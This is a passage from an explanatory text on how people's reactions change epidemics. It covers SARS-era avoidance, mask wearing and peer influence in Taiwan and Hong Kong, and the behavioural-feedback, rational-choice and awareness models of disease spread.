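"Local" refers to where the information comes from, not to the place it describes. A newspaper map of cases by county is global information because anyone can read it.

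The source of information matters because global information reaches everyone at once, while local information tends to reach the people nearest an outbreak first. In some of the models that Funk and colleagues review, awareness that spreads locally around an outbreak stops the disease completely. Local beliefs can also do harm, because if parents who distrust a vaccine live near each other, so do their unvaccinated children. Livestock farmers seem to pay more attention to nearby disease. *Modeling Dynamic Human Behavioral Changes in Animal Disease Models* (Hidano, Enticott and colleagues, 2018) describes British sheep farmers who were willing to vaccinate against bluetongue, a viral disease, once they heard of it in their region. News of cases farther away was less likely to persuade them.

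Prevalence elasticity measures only how people respond to prevalence, so it misses beliefs that spread on their own. It also can't be calculated when a disease first arrives, because a percentage rise from zero is undefined. Researchers have seldom checked their models of these responses against real behaviour. Verelst, Willem and Beutels (2016), in *Behavioural change models for infectious disease transmission*, found 178 such models published between 2010 and 2015, of which only 15% used any real data to set parameters or test results.

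### Empty waiting rooms in Taiwan

SARS reached Taiwan in March 2003. On 22 April an outbreak among patients and staff at the Ho-Ping Hospital in Taipei set off a panic. People hoarded protective equipment, and the price of a traditional antiviral remedy rose by 800%. By the time the epidemic ended that summer, 82 people had died and there had been 312 confirmed infections, or one for every 74,000 people in a population of about 23 million.

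Many people stopped going to the doctor. *Learning during a crisis* (Bennett, Chiang and Malani, 2015) reports that outpatient visits fell by 31% in April and May. The fall was almost as large in townships that never had a case as in those that did, and visits did not return to normal until September, three months after the last probable case.

Bennett and colleagues estimate that a visit to the doctor carried a risk of less than one in a million of dying from SARS, which they value at just under $2. To estimate how patients valued that risk, they used the response to a $3 fee rise at large medical centres in November 2002, which cut visits there by 3%. By that standard, people behaved during SARS as if each visit had become $17.60 more expensive. The figure is rough because it extrapolates from the response to a small price rise to a far larger fall in visits. If visits fell in proportion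 to price, a 31% fall would imply an increase of about $31. Either figure is many times the estimated value of the actual risk.

This looks like a huge overreaction partly because of hindsight. Nobody knew the figure of 312 at the time. Laboratory tests for SARS arrived only midway through the epidemic, so the public saw counts of reported and probable cases. There were 270 probable cases in the worst fortnight alone. The risk per visit might also have been higher if fewer people had stayed away. Some people may have feared quarantine more than infection, since the authorities quarantined about 131,000 people and a patient with a cough could expect to be suspected of having SARS.

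Many of the missed visits were also easy to give up, so it would not have taken much fear to prevent them. Taiwanese patients paid $5 or less to see a doctor, and 38% of outpatient visits were for colds, sore throats and similar complaints. Visits for respiratory illness fell by more than half, more than visits of any other kind.

But people also skipped visits that mattered more. Bennett and colleagues found 520 excess deaths from causes other than SARS during the epidemic, over six times the number of deaths from SARS. They think missed medical care is the most likely reason, though the evidence is mainly the timing.

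### The influence of peers

If perceived risk did not come from local cases, it may have come from other people. Someone who sees the neighbours avoiding the clinic may conclude that they know of a danger and stay away too, which may lead others to do the same. A small fear can grow this way without any new infections.

It is hard to show that neighbours influenced each other to stop going to the doctor, because they may have read the same newspaper, or their doctor may have closed the surgery. Bennett and colleagues used insurance records from a sample of a million people. They treated patients who saw the same doctor at the same facility as a peer group, because most people choose a doctor near home, often on a friend's advice. Then they compared long-time residents with people who had moved to the area since 2001. A closed surgery or an alarming headline affects both groups, but newcomers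 know fewer of their neighbours. If long-time residents followed their peers more closely than newcomers did, and the difference grew during SARS, the increase is evidence of peer influence.

The difference did grow. Long-time residents responded most to the national case count, less to their peers, and least to the number of cases in their own township. Bennett writes in *How Do People React to a Novel Epidemic?*, a USC Schaeffer Center piece for a general audience, that the peer effect was half the size of the response to national counts, enough to explain about a quarter of the fall in visits.

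Peer influence mattered most after the initial shock. In a simulation that Bennett and colleagues built from their estimates, official case counts alone produced the first sharp drop in visits. When the epidemic ended, visits were still almost 20% below normal, and peer influence accounted for about a third of the shortfall. Funk and colleagues would class the case counts as global, prevalence-based information and the peer influence as local, belief-based information.

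The comparison assumes that nothing else about SARS affected the two groups differently. This may not be true, because long-time residents were about seven years older on average and also reacted more strongly to the national count. If they were simply more sensitive to alarming news, including news about their own doctor's clinic, some of the apparent peer influence would actually be a reaction to the news. Two checks make this less likely. A second method, which allowed directly for shocks to long-time residents, gave similar results. The researchers also found no such peer effect at Chinese New Year, when visits drop by 20% to 30% because families travel and clinics close. The estimate may even be too low, since the method cancels out any influence that peers had on newcomers. However, the method can't show whether people who stayed at home because their neighbours did had concluded that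 the clinic was dangerous or were just imitating them.

### Masks and crowds in Hong Kong

Hong Kong had a much larger outbreak, with 1,755 cases and 300 deaths. *Monitoring community responses to the SARS epidemic in Hong Kong* (2003) surveyed 1,397 residents by telephone in ten rounds between 21 March and 12 May to follow behaviour as the epidemic rose and fell.

Frequent mask wearing rose from 11.5% on 21 March to 84.3% on 1 April. The first figure comes from only 80 interviews, but the rise is far too large for sampling error to explain. Hand washing and home disinfection also increased. Over the same period, reported new cases climbed from 25 on 23 March to a peak of 80 on 31 March.

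After that, people relaxed some precautions but kept others. New cases fell to 28 on 10 April and to fewer than ten a day from early May. People began to return to crowded places and public transport although the total number of cases was still growing, so they seem to have been responding to new infections rather than the running total. About 84% of people were still wearing masks on 12 May. One likely reason is that wearing a mask disrupts daily life less than staying away from buses and restaurants. Fewer people also now thought that avoiding public places was useful, while confidence in masks and hand washing remained high.

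In the rising phase, the share of people taking each precaution correlated strongly with the previous day's case counts, at between 0.81 and 0.97. These correlations are weaker evidence of a response to prevalence than their size suggests, because they come from at most six rounds of interviews over 12 days, when nearly everything to do with SARS was increasing, including the volume of official advice.

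Only about 9% of respondents thought that they were likely to catch SARS, but 48% feared catching it in public places. These figures are shares of people, not estimates of probability, so they can't be compared directly with the actual risk, which was about one in 4,000 over the whole outbreak. The two answers can be consistent, because someone who is afraid of crowded trains may stop taking them and then reasonably judge their own risk to be low. The questions may also measure different things. Hidano and colleagues distinguish a reasoned estimate of risk from worry about it, and one can be high while the other is low. In the Hong Kong surveys, people who worried about infection were more likely to wash their hands often and disinfect their homes. The strongest predictor of wearing a mask was believing that masks worked, and people who believed this had about seven times the odds of wearing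 one.

Many of the beliefs behind these choices were guesses. Leung, Lam and colleagues, in *The impact of community psychological responses on outbreak control*, surveyed 1,115 adults at the height of the outbreak. About 55% thought that SARS could travel through the air, which scientists disputed among themselves, and 40% did not know that they might catch it from contaminated objects. *SARS-related Perceptions in Hong Kong* describes people forming their views "bottom-up" because they lacked confirmed official information. In the early surveys, nine people in ten followed the news of SARS every day, mostly on television, and fewer than one in ten of them named friends as a source. This does not rule out peer influence like that found in Taiwan, because people can copy their neighbours without thinking of them as a source of information.

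Some of the fear persisted after the outbreak ended. Around the new year of 2004, six months later, two-thirds of the people surveyed for *SARS-related Perceptions in Hong Kong* said that they would avoid visiting hospitals. No prevalence elasticity could predict this, because the city had no cases at the time. In Taiwan, the memory of SARS still made people more vigilant when COVID-19 arrived in 2020, according to *Voluntary Reduction of Social Interaction during the COVID-19 Pandemic in Taiwan*.

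### Whether the precautions worked

*SARS Transmission, Risk Factors, and Prevention in Hong Kong* (Lau et al., 2004) compared 330 patients who had no known source of infection to healthy people of the same age and sex. In the days before they fell ill, 28% of the patients had often worn a mask in public, compared with 59% of the healthy group. After adjustment for other differences, frequent mask wearers had about a third of the odds of infection. Frequent hand washing and thorough home disinfection were also associated with lower odds.

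The result for disinfection casts a little doubt on the others. The analysis left out people who had probably caught SARS from someone in their own household, so it isn't clear how disinfecting the home would have protected the rest. Lau and colleagues suggest small, unnoticed contamination of buildings as an explanation. A simpler one is that people who disinfect their homes are careful in many other ways, and the same could be true of people who wear masks. Patients also answered these questions after falling ill, which may have affected their memories.

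Visits to crowded places made no difference, since about 22% of the patients and 21% of the healthy group had been to them often. By contrast, 41% of the patients had visited a hospital or clinic (other than the Prince of Wales Hospital, the site of an early outbreak), compared with 17% of the healthy group. Avoiding crowds, the precaution that disrupted daily life most, may therefore have achieved the least. But most people in those crowds were wearing masks, and the crowds were thinner than usual, so the comparison can't show how dangerous a packed train of people without masks would have been.

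Other infections offer a broader test, because anything that blocks SARS in the community should also block other respiratory viruses. In *Respiratory Infections during SARS Outbreak, Hong Kong, 2003*, Lo, Tsang and colleagues (2005) used a government laboratory's records to calculate the share of samples that tested positive for four common viruses, and compared each month of 2003 with the average for the same month in the previous five years.

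| Virus | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | −82% | −88% | −58% |
| Parainfluenza | −91% | −96% | −97% |
| Respiratory syncytial virus | −94% | −95% | −95% |
| Adenovirus | −81% | −94% | −100% |
| Hepatitis B (for comparison) | +41% | +65% | −29% |

Hepatitis B spreads through blood, so masks and empty streets should not affect it, and it shows no similar fall. More testing could explain part of the drop in April, when worried doctors sent in nearly three times the usual number of samples, which lowered the share that tested positive. It can't explain the drop in May or June, when testing had returned to normal.

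Three of the four viruses recovered once the fear had passed, though the season for respiratory syncytial virus, which mainly affects infants, came late, from August to October. Adenovirus was still 84% below normal in December, long after most precautions had lapsed. That figure comes from the monthly data of Lo and colleagues, who nevertheless describe a rebound in all four viruses. Something other than avoidance was probably keeping adenovirus low, and may have contributed to its fall in the spring.

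Even if changes in behaviour caused most of the decline, it is impossible to say how much of that change was voluntary. Hong Kong suspended all school classes on 29 March, as mask wearing was rising sharply. The authorities also closed various public places, and the government led an intense hygiene campaign that urged people to take many of the precautions recorded in the surveys. Closing schools could have cut these infections substantially by itself, since children pass them on readily. Lo and colleagues could not separate the effects of these measures, and they say their study does not establish cause and effect. Their figures are good evidence that a city can suppress respiratory viruses without a vaccine, but weak evidence that its residents would do so without government intervention.

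### The part played by hospitals

SARS spread differently from influenza. Of the 1,192 Hong Kong patients whom Lau and colleagues could classify, 44.5% were hospital workers, inpatients or hospital visitors, and wearing masks on the street could do little to prevent infections on hospital wards. Only 9.9% had caught the disease in the community from an unidentified source.

Studies of transmission conclude that isolation did much to end the epidemic. SARS patients were most infectious after their symptoms began, when they already knew they were ill. *Epidemiology, transmission dynamics and control of SARS* (2004) argues that simple measures such as isolating patients and quarantining their contacts worked because of this timing and the low transmissibility of the virus.

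Cori, Boëlle and colleagues (2009), in *Temporal Variability and Social Heterogeneity in Disease Transmission*, estimated daily changes in transmission in Hong Kong's hospitals and in the rest of the city. Transmission in hospitals had fallen almost to zero by late March. It fell less sharply in the community. Isolation also shortened the time that infectious patients spent in the community. They spent over 60% of their infectious period outside hospital at the start, less than 20% by early April, and less than 5% at the very end.

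The timing also counts against masks as the main cause. Cori and colleagues estimate that the reproduction number for new cases dropped below 1 on 13 March for healthcare workers and on 20 March for the general population. The next day, only 11.5% of people were wearing masks. Masks may have had more effect than these dates suggest, because someone who fell ill on 20 March could infect others for about nine days, by which time masks were common. Still, the reproduction number fell early, and avoidance by the general public probably hastened a decline that had already begun. In Singapore, too, the authorities learned to isolate patients faster as the outbreak went on, and Drake, Chew and Ma (2006), in *Societal Learning in Epidemics*, found that the speed of such learning noticeably affects the size of an outbreak.

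Taiwan's hospitals were slower to bring SARS under control. Hsieh, Chen and Hsu (2004), in *SARS Outbreak, Taiwan, 2003*, conclude that hospitalised patients with suspected SARS who were still waiting for a firm classification were a major source of new infections. Taiwanese patients who stayed away had badly overestimated the risk of an ordinary visit, but they were right that SARS was spreading through the health system. Bennett and colleagues think their absence made the outbreak easier to control, though nobody has measured by how much. Small clinics handle about 70% of outpatient care in Taiwan, so many of the missed appointments were probably at places where the risk of catching SARS was low.

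## Epidemic models in which people react

The people of Hong Kong and Taiwan changed their habits within weeks, and SARS was over within months. Modellers add behavioural feedback to the SIR model to work out what such a response would do to an epidemic that isolation could not stop. The simplest version adds only one parameter, and it turns a short epidemic with a high peak into a low, very long one.

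### A transmission rate that falls as prevalence rises

In the plain SIR model, an uninfected person's daily risk of infection is βI, where I now stands for the infected share of the population. If prevalence doubles, so does the risk. Capasso and Serio (1978) replaced this proportional relationship with a curve. The risk rises almost in proportion to prevalence while infections are rare, then levels off as people become more careful, and may even fall when prevalence is very high (Proverbio, Tessarin and Giordano, 2025, *Recent trends in socio-epidemic modelling*).

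The easiest such curve to work with comes from dividing β by 1 + aI, where a is people's sensitivity to prevalence. If a is zero, nobody reacts. Otherwise people halve transmission when prevalence reaches 1/a. With S as the susceptible share, the equations become:

dS/dt = −βSI/(1 + aI)

dI/dt = βSI/(1 + aI) − γI

Dividing new infections by recoveries gives the effective reproduction number:

Rt = R0 × S/(1 + aI)

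Immunity lowers the top of this fraction and avoidance raises the bottom. Infections stop growing when Rt is 1, which happens at a prevalence of:

I* = (R0 × S − 1)/a

Prevalence moves towards I* from either side, because people are careful enough above I* to make infections fall and relaxed enough below it to let them rise.

If people in the invented town of 100,000 stay infectious for ten days instead of five but infect others at half the daily rate, R0 is still 2.5, and prevalence still peaks at about 23% when nobody reacts. If the residents have a sensitivity of 1,500, they halve transmission when 67 people are infectious. I* is then (2.5 − 1)/1,500, or 0.1%, while nearly everyone is susceptible. Starting from one case, prevalence gets close to this level in about ten weeks and stays there, with about 100 people infectious and ten new infections a day. By then the residents have cut transmission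 by 60%, the reduction needed to keep infections steady when R0 is 2.5.

The plateau sinks very slowly, because those ten infections a day gradually use up the susceptible population. New infections match recoveries, so the susceptible share falls by γI* a day:

dS/dt = −γ(R0 × S − 1)/a

The susceptible share slowly falls towards 1/R0, or 40%. The time constant, which is the time the gap takes to shrink to 37% of its starting size, is a/(γR0) = 1,500/(0.1 × 2.5) = 6,000 days, or about 16 years. After one year, only about 3.5% of the town has caught the disease.

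Alutto, Cianfanelli and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral-feedback SIR epidemic model*, found a quantity that stays constant throughout such an epidemic, like the one for the plain SIR model. If β itself does not vary and the epidemic starts from very few cases, it links prevalence directly to the susceptible share. With c = a/R0:

I = S/(c − 1) − 1/a − [1/(c − 1) − 1/a] × S^c

The peak and the final size follow from this formula. For R0 = 2.5 they are:

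| Sensitivity (a) | Prevalence at which people halve transmission | Peak prevalence | Infected in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 23% | 89% |
| 15 | 6.7% | 6% | 67% |
| 150 | 0.67% | 0.9% | 61% |
| 1,500 | 0.067% | 0.1% | 60% |

Greater sensitivity lowers the peak almost without limit, but at least 60% of the town is still eventually infected, because people relax as infections fall and only immunity then keeps Rt below 1. In the long run, avoidance of this kind prevents only the overshoot, meaning the infections beyond that 60%. But if a vaccine arrived after a year, over 96% of the town could still benefit from it.

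In this model, a 1% rise in prevalence cuts transmission by aI/(1 + aI) per cent. This prevalence elasticity is close to zero when infections are rare, 0.6 on the plateau, and less than 1 at any prevalence. An uninfected person's daily risk therefore always rises with prevalence, although it can never exceed β/a. This means the model cannot produce the falling hazard that Philipson reported from San Francisco. Dividing the transmission rate by 1 + bI² instead of 1 + aI can produce a falling hazard, and Proverbio and colleagues include that curve among the standard choices.

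### Why there is only one peak

Capasso and Serio proved that an epidemic with this kind of feedback still has a single peak, as Alutto and colleagues note in their work on networks. People relax after the peak, but this cannot start a second wave. Prevalence can only change direction when Rt is exactly 1. At that moment prevalence is steady, so behaviour is not changing, but the susceptible share is still falling, which pushes Rt down. Rt can therefore cross 1 only from above, and only once.

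The proof assumes that people respond immediately to current prevalence, that nobody loses immunity, and that nobody tires of taking precautions. If immunity wore off, the supply of susceptible people would never run low and the plateau could last indefinitely. If people tired of taking precautions, a would shrink over time and I* would rise.

Two more assumptions affect the height of the plateau. The first is that people see every infection. If they see only 10% of infections, prevalence must be ten times as high to cause the same reaction, so I* in the town is 1% instead of 0.1%.

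The other assumption is that people can cut their contacts as far as they like. Andò, De Reggi and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior-induced oscillations in epidemic outbreaks with distributed memory*, add a minimum level of contact for essential activities. If those activities alone gave the town's disease a reproduction number of 0.5, the plateau would be twice as high, because people would have to be more frightened to make the same overall cut. If they alone gave a reproduction number above 1, there would be no plateau, and infections would grow until immunity stopped them.

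### How a response delay causes waves

Suppose the residents react to the prevalence of 30 days earlier. When 100 people are infectious, the residents are still responding to a single case, so they do almost nothing. Infections keep growing until the residents have seen enough old cases to cut transmission by 60%. By then about 1,800 people are infectious, nearly 20 times the plateau level. A month later the residents respond to that peak and cut transmission by more than 95%, although infections have already fallen a long way. Prevalence drops far below the plateau, the residents eventually notice and relax, and the next wave begins. With a two-week delay, the first peak would be only about twice the plateau.

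A short calculation shows how long the delay has to be. Let h be the percentage gap between prevalence and I*, and τ the response delay. While the gap is small and few people are immune, it changes at the rate:

dh/dt = −k × h(t − τ), with k = γ(1 − 1/R0)

In the well-known solution to equations of this form, prevalence settles without waves if kτ is below 1/e (about 0.37). Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), waves appear but fade. Above π/2, they continue until immunity builds up. In the town, k is 0.06 per day, so waves appear once the delay τ exceeds about 6 days and stop fading once it exceeds about 26. At that second threshold, each wave lasts four times the delay, or about 105 days. Greater caution lowers the waves, but it doesn't make them less likely, because sensitivity does not appear in the formula.

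Philipson similarly found that demand for vaccination, even among short-sighted people, produces cycles only if it lags behind prevalence.

Real people do not all react after the same number of days, which makes waves less likely. Andò and colleagues modelled a response spread over a range of delays, with people reacting to new cases instead of prevalence. If the most recent cases always influence people most and older cases progressively less, the waves die out however long people's memories are. Waves persist only if most of the response comes after about the same delay. In their examples of a very infectious disease with a four-day infectious period, the average delay had to be at least 10 to 20 days, and each wave lasted about 40 days. With an R0 near 2 and an average delay of 14 days, waves persisted only if the delays were tightly bunched, and even a small amount of unavoidable contact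 could stop them. News travels faster than this, but people who wait for hospitals to fill or for deaths to rise could easily be two or three weeks behind.

Reacting at the same prevalence can have a similar effect to reacting at the same time. Panicker and Sasidevan (2025), in *Herd Immunity with Spatial Adaptation Based on Global Prevalence Information*, modelled people who shrink the distance over which they can catch or pass on a disease. When almost everyone switched to caution at nearly the same prevalence, infections oscillated. The peak was lowest when people's responses were spread over a moderate range of prevalence. The model runs in discrete time steps, which adds a small delay.

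In the model in *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness* (2026), infections come in waves even if nobody reacts, because each wave uses up susceptible people and births replace them. Waves in epidemic data therefore do not prove that behaviour caused them. In the model, awareness lowered long-run prevalence from 5.8% to 1.6% and made the waves longer and slower to fade.

### Plateaus and shoulders when people react to deaths

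During COVID-19, deaths in many American states rose quickly and fell slowly. Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, asked whether people's reactions to deaths could explain this. Their model adds a stage between catching the disease and becoming infectious, and divides transmission by:

1 + (δ/δc)^k

Here δ is the daily death rate, δc is the death rate at which people halve transmission, and k (unrelated to the k above) sets how abruptly they react. With a high k, people mostly ignore deaths below δc and respond strongly above it. While few people are immune, Rt is 1 when the whole expression equals R0, so deaths level off at:

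δ = δc × (R0 − 1)^(1/k)

Weitz and colleagues used a population of ten million, an R0 of 3 and a δc of 50 deaths a day. Deaths then level off at about 100 a day if k is 1, 71 if k is 2, and 59 if k is 4. The fatality rate does not appear in the formula, so a less deadly disease causes about as many deaths a day on the plateau but infects more people. A plateau of 100 deaths a day corresponds to 10,000 infections a day if 1% of infections are fatal, and 20,000 if 0.5% are.

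Deaths decline slowly because each fall in deaths makes people less careful, which cancels most of the fall. If people tolerate few deaths, the death rate settles on a nearly flat plateau that can last much longer than the initial rise. If they tolerate more, the number of susceptible people falls faster, and deaths decline in a long slope that the researchers call a shoulder. In both cases, much of the danger may remain after the peak, because most of the population may still be susceptible.

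Deaths also lag behind infections. When Weitz and colleagues added a hospital stay before death, averaging between 7 and 28 days, deaths swung above and below the plateau, and longer stays produced larger swings. This is the same response delay as in the town, but here it comes from the disease, so it would remain even if every death were reported immediately.

How people respond to past deaths changes the outcome more than any of these details. If they respond to the total number of deaths as well as the daily number, their caution never wears off, because the total cannot fall, and the epidemic declines quickly after its peak. The researchers also modelled the opposite, fatigue, in which people drift back to their old habits as deaths accumulate. They added it because mobility in most of the 17 states studied had begun to recover before deaths peaked, which earlier versions of the model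 could not explain. With fatigue, infections grew until immunity stopped them, unless people kept up some precaution that made each contact safer, such as wearing a mask.

### Models in which people choose

None of these equations explains why people have the sensitivity they have. Economists try to derive it from what people want. Geoffard and Philipson (1996), in *Rational Epidemics and Their Public Control*, modelled people who decide in each period whether to protect themselves. Going without protection brings an immediate benefit, g, such as an evening with friends. It also brings a chance of infection, βI, and infection would cost the person a future loss, L. The person takes the risk as long as g is at least βI × L, and so starts to take care when prevalence passes:

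K = g/(βL)

Suppose a resident of the town values a day of normal life at $5 more than a day of complete caution, and values avoiding infection at $20,000. With a β of 0.25 per day, the threshold K is 5/(0.25 × 20,000), or 0.1%. K doubles if staying in bothers the resident twice as much, and halves if the disease is twice as harmful or twice as easy to catch.

If everyone had the same threshold, prevalence would climb to 0.1% and stay there, with just enough people taking care to hold Rt at 1. If thresholds differ, people become cautious one after another. If the share still taking risks happened to be 1/(1 + aI), the early epidemic would look the same as in the simpler feedback model. Geoffard and Philipson describe conditions under which one can infer the distribution of thresholds from prevalence over time, but this only works if people do choose in this way, and one cannot tell whether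 they do from a curve that rises and levels off.

Deriving the threshold lets a modeller predict how behaviour will change when the disease does. A modeller who has only estimated the parameter a for one strain cannot tell what its value would be for a deadlier one. Under the decision rule, the deadlier strain's larger loss gives a lower K.

A short-sighted person compares today's benefit with the risk at today's prevalence, treating the loss from infection as fixed. A forward-looking person also considers the future. Toxvaerd (2010), in *Recurrent Infection and Externalities in Prevention*, studied a disease that people can catch again after recovering and found that fully rational, forward-looking people behave just as short-sighted ones do on the way to the long-run level of infection. One person's choice is too small to affect prevalence, and protection such as a condom works only while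 it is in use, so only today's prevalence matters for today's decision. Vaccination is different because its protection lasts, so people deciding whether to get vaccinated must also consider future prevalence.

Looking ahead matters more when infection brings immunity, because L then depends on the chance of catching the disease later. If a resident of the town expects a 60% chance of catching it eventually whatever they do today, their loss from being infected today is only 40% of what it would otherwise be, and their threshold rises from 0.1% to 0.25%. Kerwin's rational fatalists in Malawi reasoned in much the same way. If the resident instead expects a vaccine next month, they can avoid nearly the whole loss and have more reason to be careful.

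In *Equilibrium Social Distancing* (Toxvaerd, 2020), people are forward-looking and gain immunity. They start to keep their distance when prevalence reaches a critical level, around the peak, and stop once enough people are immune. Without coordinating, they lower the peak and prolong the epidemic.

### When one person's caution affects another's

Because everyone reacts to the same prevalence, each person's best choice depends on everyone else's. Economists treat this as a game and look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. In Toxvaerd's 2010 model, once infection has reached its long-run level, prevalence begins to fall when some people take more care, and others then have less reason to be careful. Economists call such choices strategic substitutes.

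This can cancel a policy's effect. Suppose the town pays some residents to stay careful. The payment does not change the other residents' benefits or losses, so they relax until prevalence returns to their threshold of 0.1%. The policy lowers prevalence only if the paid group's caution is enough on its own to stop the epidemic from growing.

Making the disease harder to catch can even raise prevalence. If a drug halves β, the threshold doubles to 0.2%, and people take more risks until infection is common enough to bring their daily risk back to where it was. Toxvaerd applies this argument to pre-exposure drugs for HIV (PrEP). The argument describes the long run, and people benefit from the extra freedom before then. It also fails if the drug pushes R0 below 1, because the disease then dies out whatever people do. Evidence on condom use among people taking PrEP is mixed, which suggests that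 the rebound is much less reliable in practice than in the model.

People in this game also take more risks than would be best for the group, because they ignore the infections they might pass on. A planner who counted those infections would choose a lower prevalence. *Internal and external effects of social distancing in a pandemic* similarly finds that people who weigh social life against COVID-19 infection reduce their activity, but that the best policy would impose distancing immediately and keep it in place for a long time. Private and collective interests coincide in one special case of Toxvaerd's model, a disease from which nobody recovers. Individuals and the planner would both accept full exposure up to a threshold and choose complete protection after it.

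One person's caution can sometimes make others more cautious rather than less. Toxvaerd contrasts his model with models in which people decide whether to look for sexual partners at all. If uninfected people stop looking, those still looking are more likely to meet someone infected, which gives others a reason to stop too. Looking becomes safer when uninfected people return, so more of them do. Two identical towns could therefore end up with very different levels of infection.

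### Awareness that spreads by contact

In all of these models people somehow know the prevalence. Another group of models represents how they come to hear of the disease, often by treating fear as a second infection. Perra, Balcan and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Characterization of Behavior-Disease Models*, split susceptible people into those who behave normally and those who are afraid, who face a lower risk of infection. They compare three ways of becoming afraid:

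- meeting an infectious person
- hearing about the total number of cases in the news, which can alarm the whole population when only a few people are ill
- meeting an infectious person or someone who is already afraid

People lose their fear by meeting others who behave normally. In the version where fear spreads from person to person, the population can keep a collective memory of that fear after the infections have gone, which makes the population harder to infect next time. The memory of SARS may have worked this way in Taiwan.

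These models can produce several peaks even though nobody waits before reacting. The frightened group takes time to grow and shrink, so behaviour at any moment reflects the preceding weeks, much as it would in a model with an explicit delay. Massaro (2017), in *Resilience management during large-scale epidemic outbreaks*, attributes the extra peaks to people returning to normal too early. Caution reinforces itself until new cases decline, and then people relax because of "a false sense of security".

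More elaborate models place people on two networks, one of physical contacts that spreads infection and another of friendships, phone calls or social media that spreads awareness. Someone can then hear about an outbreak from a friend in another city before the disease comes near them. In models, awareness is more effective when it stays close to an outbreak, as Funk and colleagues reported, but *Epidemic-induced local awareness behavior inferred from surveys and genetic sequence data* (2024) notes that most research on awareness during COVID-19 looked at responses to public information instead.

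### A model based on health psychology

Fear is only one reason people take precautions. In the Health Belief Model, a theory from social psychology, six factors influence whether someone does so. People consider how likely they are to fall ill, how serious the illness would be, whether the precaution works, and how much money or effort it would take. They are also influenced by how confident they are that they can carry it out, and by cues to action, such as a poster or the sight of other people wearing masks.

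Ryan, Brindal and colleagues (2024), in *A behaviour and disease transmission model*, turned this list into equations. Let B be the share of people taking a visible precaution. The others take it up, and those who have it give it up, at these rates:

uptake rate = ω₁B + ω₂I + ω₃

abandonment rate = α₁(1 − B) + α₂

The term ω₁B represents imitation of people who take care, and ω₂I represents the threat of the disease. The constant ω₃ combines confidence, belief in the precaution and cues such as advertising. The opposing terms are α₁(1 − B), which represents imitation of people who don't take care, and α₂, which represents cost and exhaustion.

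The precaution has its own reproduction number, ω₁/(α₁ + α₂). If this number were above 1, the precaution would spread by imitation even without any disease. With Ryan and colleagues' values, the number is 0.4/(1.25 + 0.6), or about 0.22, so imitation alone could not keep people wearing masks, and they do so because of the threat and the constant encouragement.

The researchers also calculated what share of the population would have to keep up a perfectly effective precaution in the long run to eliminate a disease. The share was 73% for a disease with an R0 of 8.2 and 22% for one with an R0 of 1.5. These figures are lower than the 88% and 33% given by the formula 1 − 1/R0 because the precaution also stops transmission by anyone who takes it up while infectious. Most of the improvements they tested, such as doubling the effect of imitation, made little difference to long-run prevalence. Increasing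 the sense of threat or making the precaution less of a burden had a larger effect.

The equations contain less psychology than the theory behind them. Likelihood and seriousness are both multiples of prevalence, so they are combined into one number, ω₂. Three other influences are combined into ω₃, so researchers could not tell from data on infections and mask use whether people wore masks because they trusted them or because the government advertised them. The parameter values come from earlier models of fear, not from measurements of health beliefs. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that such values are hard to estimate and that the Health Belief Model neglects emotion. Everyone in their model also knows the current prevalence exactly, which people in the SARS outbreak did not.

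### Information, motive and imitation

The families of models differ most in what they suppose people know and why people act on it.

| Family | What people know | Why they take care |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback equations | Prevalence, new cases or deaths, now or after a delay | The equations leave this open |
| Rational choice | Prevalence, the risk of infection and the harm it does; forward-looking people also foresee the epidemic's course | The expected loss exceeds the cost of precautions |
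| Awareness by contact | What they pick up from people they meet or from the news | Fear, which spreads and fades |
| Health Belief Model | Prevalence and how many others are taking care | A mixture of threat, confidence, benefits, costs and cues |

Economists and behavioural scientists criticise these models for different reasons. *Nash SIR* (2020) contrasts equilibrium models with epidemiological work that assumes a pattern of caution, such as a study of the 1918 influenza pandemic that assumed people avoided contact according to the number of recent deaths. Behavioural scientists object that modellers seldom base the motives they assume, rational or otherwise, on research into how people behave. Ryan and colleagues cite a review of 42 papers on simulations of individuals in epidemics. Only five mentioned any behavioural theory to justify why people took precautions.

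The decision rule is hard to apply if people have to know the quantities in it. The typical Malawian in Kerwin's trial, for example, overestimated the risk so much that their threshold would have been nearly a thousand times too low. A modeller can replace the true risk with perceived risk, but then needs a theory of how people perceive risk, which the rule does not provide.

Imitation is a more serious problem for the choice models because it can reverse their predictions. In Toxvaerd's game, a neighbour's caution gives me a reason to relax, but if I copy my neighbours, their caution makes me more careful. Patients in Taiwan seem to have copied their peers during SARS. Both effects can operate at once. If imitation acts quickly and the fall in prevalence acts later, a small scare could produce a large early response followed by an equally large relaxation.

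Cheng, Ruktanonchai and colleagues (2025), in *Social, mobility and contact networks in shaping health behaviours and infectious disease*, found that models of whole populations often overlook such social influence and the differences between individuals. Their review shows that this is hard to correct, partly because similar people tend to become friends, so friends who act alike may not be copying each other. In one study of how a product spread, this similarity accounted for more than half of the adoptions that looked like contagion. People may also need to see several friends take a precaution before they follow, whereas many models assume that one contact can be enough, as it is for an infection.

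Knowing or worrying about a disease may not translate simply into action either. Many awareness models assume that it does, which would let opinion surveys substitute for records of behaviour. Proverbio and colleagues tested this assumption with survey answers from nine Italian regions between May 2021 and June 2022. People's awareness, beliefs and trust poorly predicted how many of them wore masks. Mask rules were in force for much of that time, which would weaken the link, but a model that treats worry as equivalent to mask wearing would still have been wrong there.

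## Why avoidance fades as cases fall, and how Ebola was still contained

People slow an epidemic by bringing Rt down towards 1 while cases are numerous and frightening. To end it, they have to keep Rt below 1 until the last infectious person has recovered or died, which means staying careful when there is little left to fear. Caution that rises and falls with prevalence can therefore slow an epidemic but not end it. Yet Ebola died out in West Africa while nearly everyone there was still susceptible.

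### Why caution that follows prevalence cannot end an epidemic

Suppose people's caution depends only on current prevalence, and that they behave normally when nobody is infected. The rest follows in four steps.

1. As prevalence approaches zero, avoidance disappears and people return to their usual contacts.
2. Only immunity then holds transmission down, so Rt approaches R0 × S, where S is the susceptible share.
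3. If S is above 1/R0, this product is above 1, and the few remaining infections multiply.
4. Prevalence can therefore stay near zero only once at least 1 − 1/R0 of the population is immune.

This is why even strong reactions in the invented town, where R0 was 2.5, reduced the share of people infected only from 89% to 60%. Avoidance alone could not keep the share below 60% permanently. The same limit applies when people react late, because their caution also fades.

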